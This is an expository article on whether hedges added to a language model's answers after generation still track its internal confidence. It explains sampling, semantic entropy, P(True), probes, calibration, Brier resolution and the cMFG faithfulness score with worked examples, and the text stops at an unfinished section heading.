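# Does adding hedges after generation separate a language model's stated confidence from what it knows?

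## Hedges and how they get into an AI model's answer

A hedge is a word or phrase that makes a claim sound less certain, such as "possibly", "probably" or "I think". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes put hedges in their answers. Software or further training can also add or remove hedges once an answer exists. Readers tend to treat a hedge as information, so an answer that opens with "I'm not sure" seems to need more checking than one that does not. Whether a hedge carries information about the answer depends on how it got there.

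### How a language model produces an answer

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the system picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and repeats the calculation. After "all", the next word is "the" with probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

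Because of this random draw, which engineers call sampling, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The runs agree when nearly all the probability is on one answer and differ when it is spread over several. A developer can turn off the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but this hides the spread without removing it.

A model asked ten times for the year of a minor treaty might give answer A six times, B three times and C once. A user who asks only once might see "The answer is A," with no sign that the model also gives other answers. The share of runs that give A, 0.6, is a rough estimate of the model's internal confidence in A, meaning how strongly it holds that answer. It is not the chance that A is true, since a model can give the same wrong year all ten times. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measured internal confidence in much this way in *Can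 Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, using 20 extra answers per question.

Training determines both how much a model's answers vary and the wording around them. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning then turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on example requests and responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model and then optimize the language model against it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and its score serves as a proxy for their approval. Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with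 checkable answers, such as mathematics.

No step in this standard recipe compares an answer's wording with the spread behind it, and some of the training material pushes towards confident wording. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, sorted the certainty words in four instruction-tuning datasets. In three of the four, words that strengthen a claim outnumbered words that weaken it, although many of the words were neutral or ambiguous. They also review earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. A model can therefore have a six-three-one spread over the year of the treaty and still have learned that "The answer is A." scores higher than a hedged reply.

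### Hedges, boosters and numbers

The term "hedge" comes from linguistics. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, applied it to words that serve "to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". His examples were about categories, such as calling a penguin, but not a robin, "sort of" a bird. His list included "very" and "strictly speaking" alongside "roughly" and "more or less", so a hedge in his sense could sharpen a claim as well as blur it. Later usage is narrower. For Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, a hedge shows either a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. An example is "may" in "X may cause Y".

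People also hedge for reasons other than doubt, as the second half of Hyland's definition implies. Academic writers hedge to state a claim no more strongly than the evidence allows, but also to protect their reputations if they turn out to be wrong and to show respect for readers who may disagree. Ulmer and colleagues note that people hedge more when they address someone of higher rank, such as a manager, a teacher or a parent. Hedging also varies with the subject and the kind of text. In 56 research articles, Hyland counted 18.5 hedges per 1,000 words in philosophy and 9.6 in physics. Articles also contained almost three times as many hedges as university textbooks in the same subjects.

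Language models learn from text of this kind, so they may hedge where people usually hedge, regardless of their own probabilities. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) found some support for this in a widely used pretraining dataset. On question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. They suggested that models might be mimicking such habits rather than reflecting real uncertainty. The evidence is an association in the data, and they tested GPT-4 and its predecessors, but the possibility applies to any system that learns from human writing.

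Boosters, such as "definitely", "clearly" and "undoubtedly", are the opposite of hedges. They are rarer than hedges in careful prose. For a larger set of 240 research articles, Hyland's *Disciplines and Discourses* reports 5.8 boosters and 14.5 hedges per 1,000 words. Other expressions affect certainty less directly. Zhou and colleagues point out that verbs such as "know" and "realize" presuppose that what follows is true. A phrase such as "according to Wikipedia" can raise or lower a reader's trust, depending on the source named. Most readers will also take a bare statement such as "The answer is A." as confident, even though it contains no booster.

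Confidence can also come as a number, as in "I am 60% sure that the answer is A." Numbers are easier to check than words, whose meanings vary. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. This helps to explain why 61% of the methods in their survey of 53 publications had models give numbers, while only 19% worked hedges naturally into the answer. But numbers can suggest more precision than the speaker has. People round to multiples of five or ten, and a chatbot's "65%" may be just as rough. The term stated confidence covers hedges, boosters, plain assertions and numbers.

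### The routes by which a hedge reaches the reader

Most simply, the model writes the hedge unprompted as part of its answer. The same calculation then produces both "probably" and "A", so the hedge could in principle reflect how probability is spread over A, B and C. However, models have often not hedged. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked several chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Yona and colleagues asked GPT and Gemini models trivia-style questions without mentioning uncertainty and found no hedges, even on questions where repeated answers disagreed.

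Hedges can come from an instruction in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) instructed 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. Such an instruction makes hedging words more probable, but not necessarily in the right places. In this study, different hedges corresponded to rather similar levels of internal confidence.

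Another possibility is to question the same model about its answer afterwards. A user or a program sends back the question together with "The answer is A." and asks how likely the answer is to be right, or asks for a rewrite with suitable caution. In one variant, the user or program asks whether the answer is true or false and measures the probability that the model gives to the word "true". The model generates a new reply, but it is the same network that produced the six-three-one split, and it can still draw on whatever it learned about the treaty. Its reply may therefore depend on the same information as the original answer. The reply may also be wrong because the input now contains A but not B or C.

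In an outside edit, a filter or a second model changes the finished text without further input from the first model. The crudest filter would work from a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) contains such lists, made to count hedges and boosters rather than edit them. The hedges include "might", "perhaps", "unclear" and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear", and the boosters include "obviously" and "certainly". A matching rule skips a word if "not" or another negation appears in the three words before it. A filter with such a list could delete every hedge it found, or add "perhaps" to the start of every sentence that lacked one. Either way, it would treat "The answer is A." the same whether the model had produced A in six of ten runs or in all ten.

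A second language model can edit more gracefully than a word list, but it has the same problem if it receives only the text. It may hedge a treaty date because such dates are easy to get wrong, in which case the hedge expresses the second model's estimate, not the first's. To do better, the second model must also receive a confidence signal, which is a measurement of the first model's internal confidence, such as the count of six in ten.

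Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 finished answers, adding a phrase such as "highly likely" to each without using any signal of the model's confidence. This suited their purpose, which was to check that their scoring method rated the phrases as people do. But a reader who came across one of the rewritten answers elsewhere could not have told that the phrase had been added without such a signal.

People describe both the follow-up question and the outside edit as adding a hedge "after generation", but the two differ in what information is available for choosing the hedge. A model reviewing its own answer can still draw on what it has learned, even if it uses that knowledge badly. An outside editor has no access to that knowledge unless someone supplies it. Ulmer and colleagues draw a related distinction between wording that reports an estimate made by a separate method and wording in which a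 model estimates and reports its uncertainty in one step. An outside edit with a confidence signal is of the first kind, and a model's review of its own answer is of the second. An outside edit without a signal is neither, because it has no estimate of the first model's confidence to report.

Finally, training can change how the model writes. Ulmer and colleagues describe a supervised version, in which developers use a separate method to estimate the model's confidence in each of a set of answers. They translate the estimates into hedges or numbers, add these to the answers and train the model on the result. The training examples are therefore edited answers, but the trained model hedges as it writes. Other developers use reinforcement learning and reward the model for stating an appropriate level of confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty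 Expression in LLMs* (2026) is a recent example. Training can also remove hedges, as it may when a reward model gives hedged answers lower scores.

### The question

The central question is whether the certainty a reader sees still varies with the model's internal confidence after a hedge is added to an answer or removed from it.

A single answer can't show whether a hedge reflects what the model knows. If a model answers A in six runs out of ten, "The answer is probably A" seems to describe its confidence fairly, but a filter that adds "probably" to every answer could also have produced those words. Telling the two apart requires a second question. Suppose the same model, asked for the year of a famous treaty, gives answer D in all ten runs.

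| What happens to the finished answer | Minor treaty (A in 6 of 10 runs) | Famous treaty (D in 10 of 10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | "The answer is A." | "The answer is D." |
| A filter adds "probably" to every answer | "The answer is probably A." | "The answer is probably D." |
| An editor receives the counts and hedges when runs disagree | "The answer is probably A." | "The answer is D." |

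The filter and the informed editor produce the same sentence about the minor treaty, but only the informed editor's output shows a reader that the model knows one date better than the other. The filter makes both answers sound more cautious and leaves them as hard to tell apart as before.

Removing hedges can do the same kind of damage. If the model itself had written "I think the answer is A" and "The answer is D", the reader could tell which answer was weaker. A filter that deletes "I think" to make the text crisper would make the two sentences sound equally confident.

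## What it means for a model to "know" an answer

The count of six runs in ten is one way to estimate how strongly a model favors answer A. Researchers also use the probabilities of the words in the answer, the model's own assessment of it, and the numbers inside the network. These measures often agree, but they can give opposite readings for the same answer, and an answer that scores well on all of them may still be false. Whether a hedge reflects what a model "knows" therefore depends partly on which measure is used and partly on what "knows" means.

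### Token probability

The most direct measure is the probability that the model gives to the exact words of an answer. For an answer a with n tokens to a question q, this is the product of the tokens' probabilities:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Long answers score badly on this measure. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, while ten such tokens give 0.35, although the model was equally sure of every token. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean, which they call the length-normalised probability:

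normalised P(a | q) = P(a | q)^(1/n)

Both examples then score 0.9. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this correction assumes uncertainty does not depend on length. That is sometimes wrong, because longer answers can really be more uncertain. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because researchers can compare the probabilities of the option letters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, use this method but treat the result as a stand-in for the model's uncertainty, not as the true value.

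Token probability also depends on phrasing. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 each to "The answer is A", "It was signed in A" and "The answer is B". It is twice as likely to answer A as B, but the sentence "The answer is A" has the same probability as "The answer is B".

### The model's assessment of its own answer

A second measure comes from asking the model whether its answer is true or false. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call the probability of the reply "True" P(True):

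P(True) = P("True" | q, a)

Phrasing matters less here because the model is assessing a claim rather than choosing its wording. But without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poor, typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved them, as did listing five of the model's sampled answers for comparison on short-answer tasks. For the minor treaty, the list might be A, A, B, A and C when the model assesses A.

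P(True) is a new judgement of the answer, not a record of how the model produced it. Kadavath and colleagues note that a language model usually cannot distinguish text it wrote from text someone else put in the prompt. The model could give answer A a P(True) of 0.8 even if it produced A in only six of ten runs.

### Agreement and spread across samples

Sample agreement is the measure behind the six-in-ten figure. Yona and colleagues define it for a claim A and k repeated answers as:

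sample agreement = 1 − (number of answers that contradict A) / k

Four of the ten answers about the minor treaty contradict A, so the sample agreement is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A second language model labels which answers contradict A. On 100 examples, scores based on its labels correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' labels.

Semantic entropy summarises the whole spread of answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it to deal with paraphrases. A program samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. It then works out the probability p(c) of each group c and calculates:

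semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

For the minor treaty, the three terms are 0.6 × 0.51, 0.3 × 1.20 and 0.1 × 2.30, which add up to an entropy of about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the three years were equally common, the entropy would be 1.10. For the famous treaty, it is zero because all ten runs gave D.

Grouping answers by meaning can greatly change the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to three answers. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over the wording is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy is 0.33.

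The original method calculates p(c) from token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that counts the answers in each group, as in the treaty example, and found that it performed about as well. They also describe a case where the grouping failed. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers in different groups and reported uncertainty. Sample agreement would not have this problem, because neither answer contradicts the other.

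The two measures also describe different things. Sample agreement is calculated for each claim, and is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for C. Semantic entropy is calculated for the whole question, so it is 0.90 whichever year the user sees. An editor with only the entropy could detect that the model was uncertain about the treaty question, but not that C needed a stronger hedge than A.

### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers, using answers that they have already marked as right or wrong. A common type is logistic regression:

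p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. For a new answer, the probe gives a number between 0 and 1.

Unlike the other measures, a probe needs labeled examples, and what it learns from them may not carry over to other questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple probe did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. They compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, P(True) 0.70 and the probe 0.69. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for mostly testing probes on statements that researchers had constructed rather than claims that models had generated.

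### What each measure requires

In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) order such measures by the stage of the computation they draw on. From innermost to outermost, the stages are the updates that individual components of the network make to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. Each stage determines the next, but some detail is lost each time. For example, many different sets of token probabilities can produce the same 6–3–1 split over meanings.

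| Measure | Information used | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | Meanings of repeated answers | Output only |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of repeated answers | Output only for the counting version; token probabilities for the original |
| Length-normalised probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" in a follow-up reply | Token probabilities |
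| Probe | Hidden states | The model's internals, plus marked answers for training |

The lost detail may not matter much. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers were right, adding information from one stage at a time. For one 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.871 using the meanings of 20 sampled answers, 0.884 after adding token probabilities, 0.908 after adding hidden states and 0.910 after adding the component updates. For another model, it ranged from 0.882 to 0.900. So an editor that can only send questions to a commercial chatbot can get much of the available information about whether an answer is right, though it needs 10 or 20 extra answers per question. A probe doesn't need the extra answers, but it requires access to the model's internals.

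### When the measures disagree

Sampling fails most clearly when a model repeats a mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that four models gave in all 15 samples and in their most probable response. They tested how well each measure separated these answers from right ones, then did the same for wrong answers that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models and two datasets.

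| Measure | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe (same dataset) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost automatically from the selection, because every repeated error had unanimous samples and right answers cannot have lower entropy than that. The decline in the other three measures is more informative because it suggests that these errors also look much like knowledge inside the model, although the probe could still tell many of them apart from it. Larger models in the same families made fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many repeated ones.

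But different models seldom repeat the same falsehood. A larger model from another family consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one 14-billion-parameter model had repeated an error. Tan and colleagues improved their probes by adding hidden states from a second model that had read the answer. A second model can therefore provide evidence about whether an answer is true, even without information about the first model's confidence.

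Models that reason at length before answering may repeat their mistakes more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with reasoning switched on and off, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If the right year for the minor treaty were C, there would be nine wrong answers, six of A and three of B, and the chance would be (6 × 5 + 3 × 2) / (9 × 8), or 0.5. Switching reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. It also made the models more accurate, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%. But the remaining mistakes looked more like firm knowledge, because they coincided more often. In the smaller model, a high token probability for the answer predicted right answers with reasoning off and wrong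 answers with it on.

Conversely, a model can contain information that its answers do not show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a very small model 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Half did. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of this information had reached the token probabilities. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, and the margin alone gave an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

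Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a larger gap with open questions, such as who wrote a given book. They define a model's knowledge of an answer, relative to a scoring method, as:

knowledge = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

If we score each year by how often it appears, the model's knowledge of the minor treaty is 1 when A is the right year, 0.5 when it is B and 0 when it is C. Gekhman and colleagues collected about 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and scored them with a probe, token probabilities and P(True). The probe measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best of the other methods, ranging from 14% more for one model to 57% more for another. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked first a right answer that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts.

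These results don't show that the model could have used the information. A probe is separate from the model, and it may pick out a pattern that plays no part in how the model generates its answer. Villuri and colleagues also found that, for freely written answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Some of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore come from the wording of the answers.

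### Three senses of "know"

Saying that a model "knows" the year of a treaty can mean that it gives one year a high probability, that the year is right, or that the model can use the information it contains. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a repeated error has a high probability but is false. A model can also contain a correct answer that it never uses, as when a probe ranks the answer first but the model never produces it.

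Whether a model uses what it knows can also depend on how the question is worded. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) includes an example in which a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal. When the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", the model said it did not. On another question, it said it didn't know when asked directly but gave a detailed wrong answer to the "do you know" version. A hedge based on such a reply could misrepresent what the model can answer.

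Most work on faithful hedging, including that of Yona and colleagues, uses "know" to mean that the model assigns an answer high probability. A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's confidence, whether or not the answer is true. Suppose the model gave the same year, D, for the famous treaty in all ten runs, but D is wrong. "The answer is D" is still faithful, and an editor given the count of ten in ten would be right, by this standard, not to add a hedge. But a reader who takes the plain wording as a sign that D is true will be misled. Adding "probably" would mislead the reader less but understate the model's confidence.

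A model can also be right without knowing much. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number (one that is not prime) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four. Its answers would vary widely, so semantic entropy would be high. But a model that understood composite numbers perfectly might vary its answers just as widely, because the question has dozens of right answers.

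### Doubt in the model and doubt in the world

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from missing information, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the thing itself. Doubt about the year of a treaty is normally epistemic, since the year is fixed and a reference book would settle it. Doubt about the next toss of a fair coin is aleatoric. A model that predicted heads in five runs and tails in five would have a sample agreement of 0.5 for either answer and a semantic entropy of 0.69, and more knowledge of coins would not change the confidence it should state. A model's answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. If two treaties share a name, a model may give two different years because it knows both dates.

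Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not separate these cases. The standard way to separate them is to compare many plausible versions of a model. Variation in each version's answers counts as aleatoric, and disagreement between versions counts as epistemic. If one version always answered A and another always answered B, each would have an entropy of zero, but their pooled answers would have an entropy of 0.69, all of it epistemic. Liang and colleagues note that this method is hard to apply to large language models because they have so many parameters, which are often inaccessible.

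With only one version of the model, all the measured variation counts as aleatoric, even when it arises because the model never properly learned a date. This may explain some confusing terminology. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) describes semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and Yona and colleagues use "aleatoric" for the model's own uncertainty about factual questions.

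The appropriate hedge depends on why the sampled answers disagree. "I'm not sure of the year" suits a date the model has not learned well, while "it depends which treaty you mean" suits an ambiguous question, but the answers may split 6–3–1 in both cases. Yona and colleagues left out questions they identified as ambiguous, so that disagreement between answers would mostly reflect the model's lack of knowledge.

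## Three tests of a hedge: calibration, faithfulness and resolution

A hedge such as "probably" expresses a level of confidence in an answer. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Faithfulness is how closely it matches the model's internal confidence in each answer. Resolution is how well it separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. Editing hedges after generation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or worse, so better calibration does not prove that the hedges still depend on what the model knows.

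Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, its sample agreement is 0.9 and 45 answers are right. On the other 50, its sample agreement is 0.5 and 25 answers are right. Overall accuracy is 70%. Several editors then add different hedges to the same 100 answers.

### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers usually put answers with the same or similar stated confidence into groups and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

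ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. An editor that writes "90% sure" on the firmer answers and "50% sure" on the weaker ones has an ECE of 0, because both numbers match the accuracy of their group. An editor that writes "70% sure" on every answer also has an ECE of 0, because all 100 answers fall into one group and 70% of them are right. If the answers stay as plain assertions, which count as a confidence of 1, the ECE is 0.3. The measure therefore detects missing hedges, but it gives the same score whether an editor separates firm answers from weak ones or writes the average accuracy on all of them.

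The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that a probe's ECE was 0.050 with 15 groups and 0.034 with 10, for the same answers and confidence scores.

### The Brier score and resolution

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome:

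Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the confidence stated for answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the editor puts "70% sure" on every answer, each right answer adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the total, and each wrong answer adds 0.7², or 0.49. The score is (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. If the editor instead states 90% for one group and 50% for the other, the score is (45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.17. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score is better for the editor that tells the two groups apart.

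The reason becomes clear when the score is split into three parts, a method that Ghosh and colleagues credit to a 1973 paper by Allan Murphy on weather forecasting:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − aₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Here fₖ is the confidence stated for group k, aₖ is the group's accuracy and a is the overall accuracy. Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap, so despite its name a low value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so no hedge can change it. In the example it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution is zero for the blanket "70% sure", because its only group has the overall accuracy. For the two-level hedge it is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04, which is the whole difference between 0.21 and 0.17.

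Resolution depends on how the hedges sort the answers, but not on what the hedges mean. An editor that mistakenly wrote "50% sure" on the firmer answers and "90% sure" on the weaker ones would also have a resolution of 0.04. The mistake would instead raise the reliability term to 0.16 and the Brier score to 0.33. This is useful for verbal hedges, because measuring resolution requires only a count of how often the answers containing "probably" are right, while measuring calibration also requires a number for "probably".

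Ghosh and colleagues found that the difference between calibration and resolution matters for real confidence scores. They asked five small models from one family to state their confidence in words such as "fairly confident", then converted these into probabilities. They compared these with a probe and with agreement among ten samples. They had predicted that sample agreement would have the lowest ECE and stated confidence the highest, but the three had indistinguishable ECE across the full test sets. The table covers the 842 questions with all three scores, using 10 groups.

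| Source of the confidence score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. After recalibration it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, much like the editor that adds "70% sure" to every answer. Sample agreement had twice the ECE but also twice the resolution. Even stated confidence's resolution of 0.032 may overstate how well it separates right from wrong answers, because the questions came from ten combinations of model and task. A score that varied only with the difficulty of the task would gain some resolution without separating right from wrong answers within any task.

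### Decisiveness and faithfulness

The ECE and the Brier score compare hedges with the truth. Comparing them with the model's internal confidence requires a number for the wording and a number for the model. Yona and colleagues call the first of these decisiveness and define it as the probability that a reader would give to a claim, judging only from the response:

dec(A) = Pr(A is true | response, question)

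In practice, a language model rates the wording, guided by scored examples. The rating prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) includes a sentence with "probably", scored 0.689, one with "about even", scored 0.506, and "The answer is 100", scored 1.

These ratings are only as good as their match with human readers' judgments. Yona and colleagues reported that their ratings generally agreed with survey data. But in *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) added hedges to 300 short answers and found that the original method's ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's. Their revised instructions raised it to 0.67. Gani and colleagues reached 0.88 with a newer rating model, but only 0.63 on longer texts, so small differences in faithfulness between long answers may be noise. A single number also hides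 disagreement among readers, so Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent a hedged statement by a distribution of perceived probabilities.

Refusals are hard to score. Yona and colleagues excluded them, while Gani and colleagues used instructions that assign "not enough information" the maximum decisiveness of 1. Under that rule, an editor that replaced a weak answer with a refusal would appear to have made the answer more confident.

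For internal confidence, Yona and colleagues use sample agreement. The faithfulness of a response with n claims is one minus the average gap:

faithfulness = 1 − (1 / n) × Σ |dec(A) − agreement(A)|

A score of 1 means that the confidence expressed in every claim exactly matches the model's internal confidence. Too much or too little hedging lowers the score. Other measures of internal confidence can replace sample agreement, although Gani and colleagues found that three such measures gave substantially different results for the same text.

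The first column of the table shows the decisiveness of the wording for the firmer and the weaker answers. Faithfulness is the average over all 100 answers.

| Hedges added (firmer / weaker answers) | ECE | Resolution | Brier | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| None (1.0 / 1.0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
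| 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The blanket hedge in the third row has a fairly high faithfulness of 0.80, although its wording does not change with the model's confidence. Average faithfulness is therefore not enough to show that hedges depend on what the model knows.

### What a blanket hedge scores on cMFG

Yona and colleagues recognized a related problem. If a model asserts everything plainly, its average faithfulness equals its average sample agreement, so a model that is usually sure scores high without hedging. For example, a model with agreement of 1 on 90 questions and 0.2 on another ten would score 0.92, even though it badly overstates its confidence on those ten.

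Their solution was conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A program sorts the answers into ten bins by sample agreement, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, and averages the faithfulness within each bin. It then averages the bins with equal weight:

cMFG = (1 / 10) × Σ (mean faithfulness in bin j)

The few uncertain answers now count as much as the many certain ones. If the average covers only the two bins that contain answers, the score of the model that was usually sure falls from 0.92 to 0.60.

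Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline score for a model whose hedges are independent of its confidence. Their two examples are always answering decisively and answering at a random level of decisiveness. Later papers state the point more broadly. Liu and Cohan describe 0.5 as the score when decisiveness is completely unrelated to confidence, and Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call it the worst case for uncorrelated hedges.

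The definition does not support the broader claim. Suppose every answer has the same decisiveness c, and sample agreement fills all ten bins evenly. The average gap is then (c² + (1 − c)²) / 2, which gives:

cMFG of a blanket hedge = 1 − (c² + (1 − c)²) / 2

At c = 1 the score is 0.5, as Yona and colleagues say. At c = 0.5 it is 0.75, because agreement is on average 0.25 away from the middle of the scale. Eikema and colleagues use "possible" for confidence between 0.4 and 0.55, so a filter that added "possibly" to every answer would score about 0.75.

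| Rule for wording the answers | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Always assert | 1 | 0.50 |
| Toss a coin between "certain" and "impossible" | 0 or 1 | 0.50 |
| Pick any level at random | 0 to 1, evenly | 0.67 |
| Always write "probably" | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Always write "possibly" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The original paper's second example is therefore right only for an extreme kind of randomness, and the paper does not consider a constant hedge in the middle of the scale. This omission doesn't undermine its finding that models which never hedged scored just over 0.5, because those models asserted everything. The omission matters much more for edited answers, because an editor with no information about the model could raise its cMFG from 0.5 to 0.75 by adding "possibly" throughout. That is above the 0.5 to 0.7 that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives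 as typical of leading models.

Any rule that ignores sample agreement amounts to a mixture of blanket hedges, so on average it cannot score above 0.75 when agreement fills the bins evenly. A reliably higher score is good evidence that the hedges depend on the model's confidence, but a lower score does not rule this out. For example, if a model's decisiveness rose steadily from 0.7 when agreement is 0 to 1 when agreement is complete, a reader who knew this pattern could work out the agreement exactly from the wording. Yet the model's cMFG would be 0.65, lower than if it used "possibly" in every answer.

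A graph of decisiveness against agreement avoids this confusion, because a blanket hedge appears as a flat line. Yona and colleagues drew such graphs for two of their highest-scoring combinations of model and prompt, and found only a weak correlation. Researchers can also compare the average agreement behind different phrases. Liu and Cohan found that different hedges corresponded to rather similar levels of internal confidence, a lack of separation that cMFG alone can miss.

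### The revised score, cMFG*

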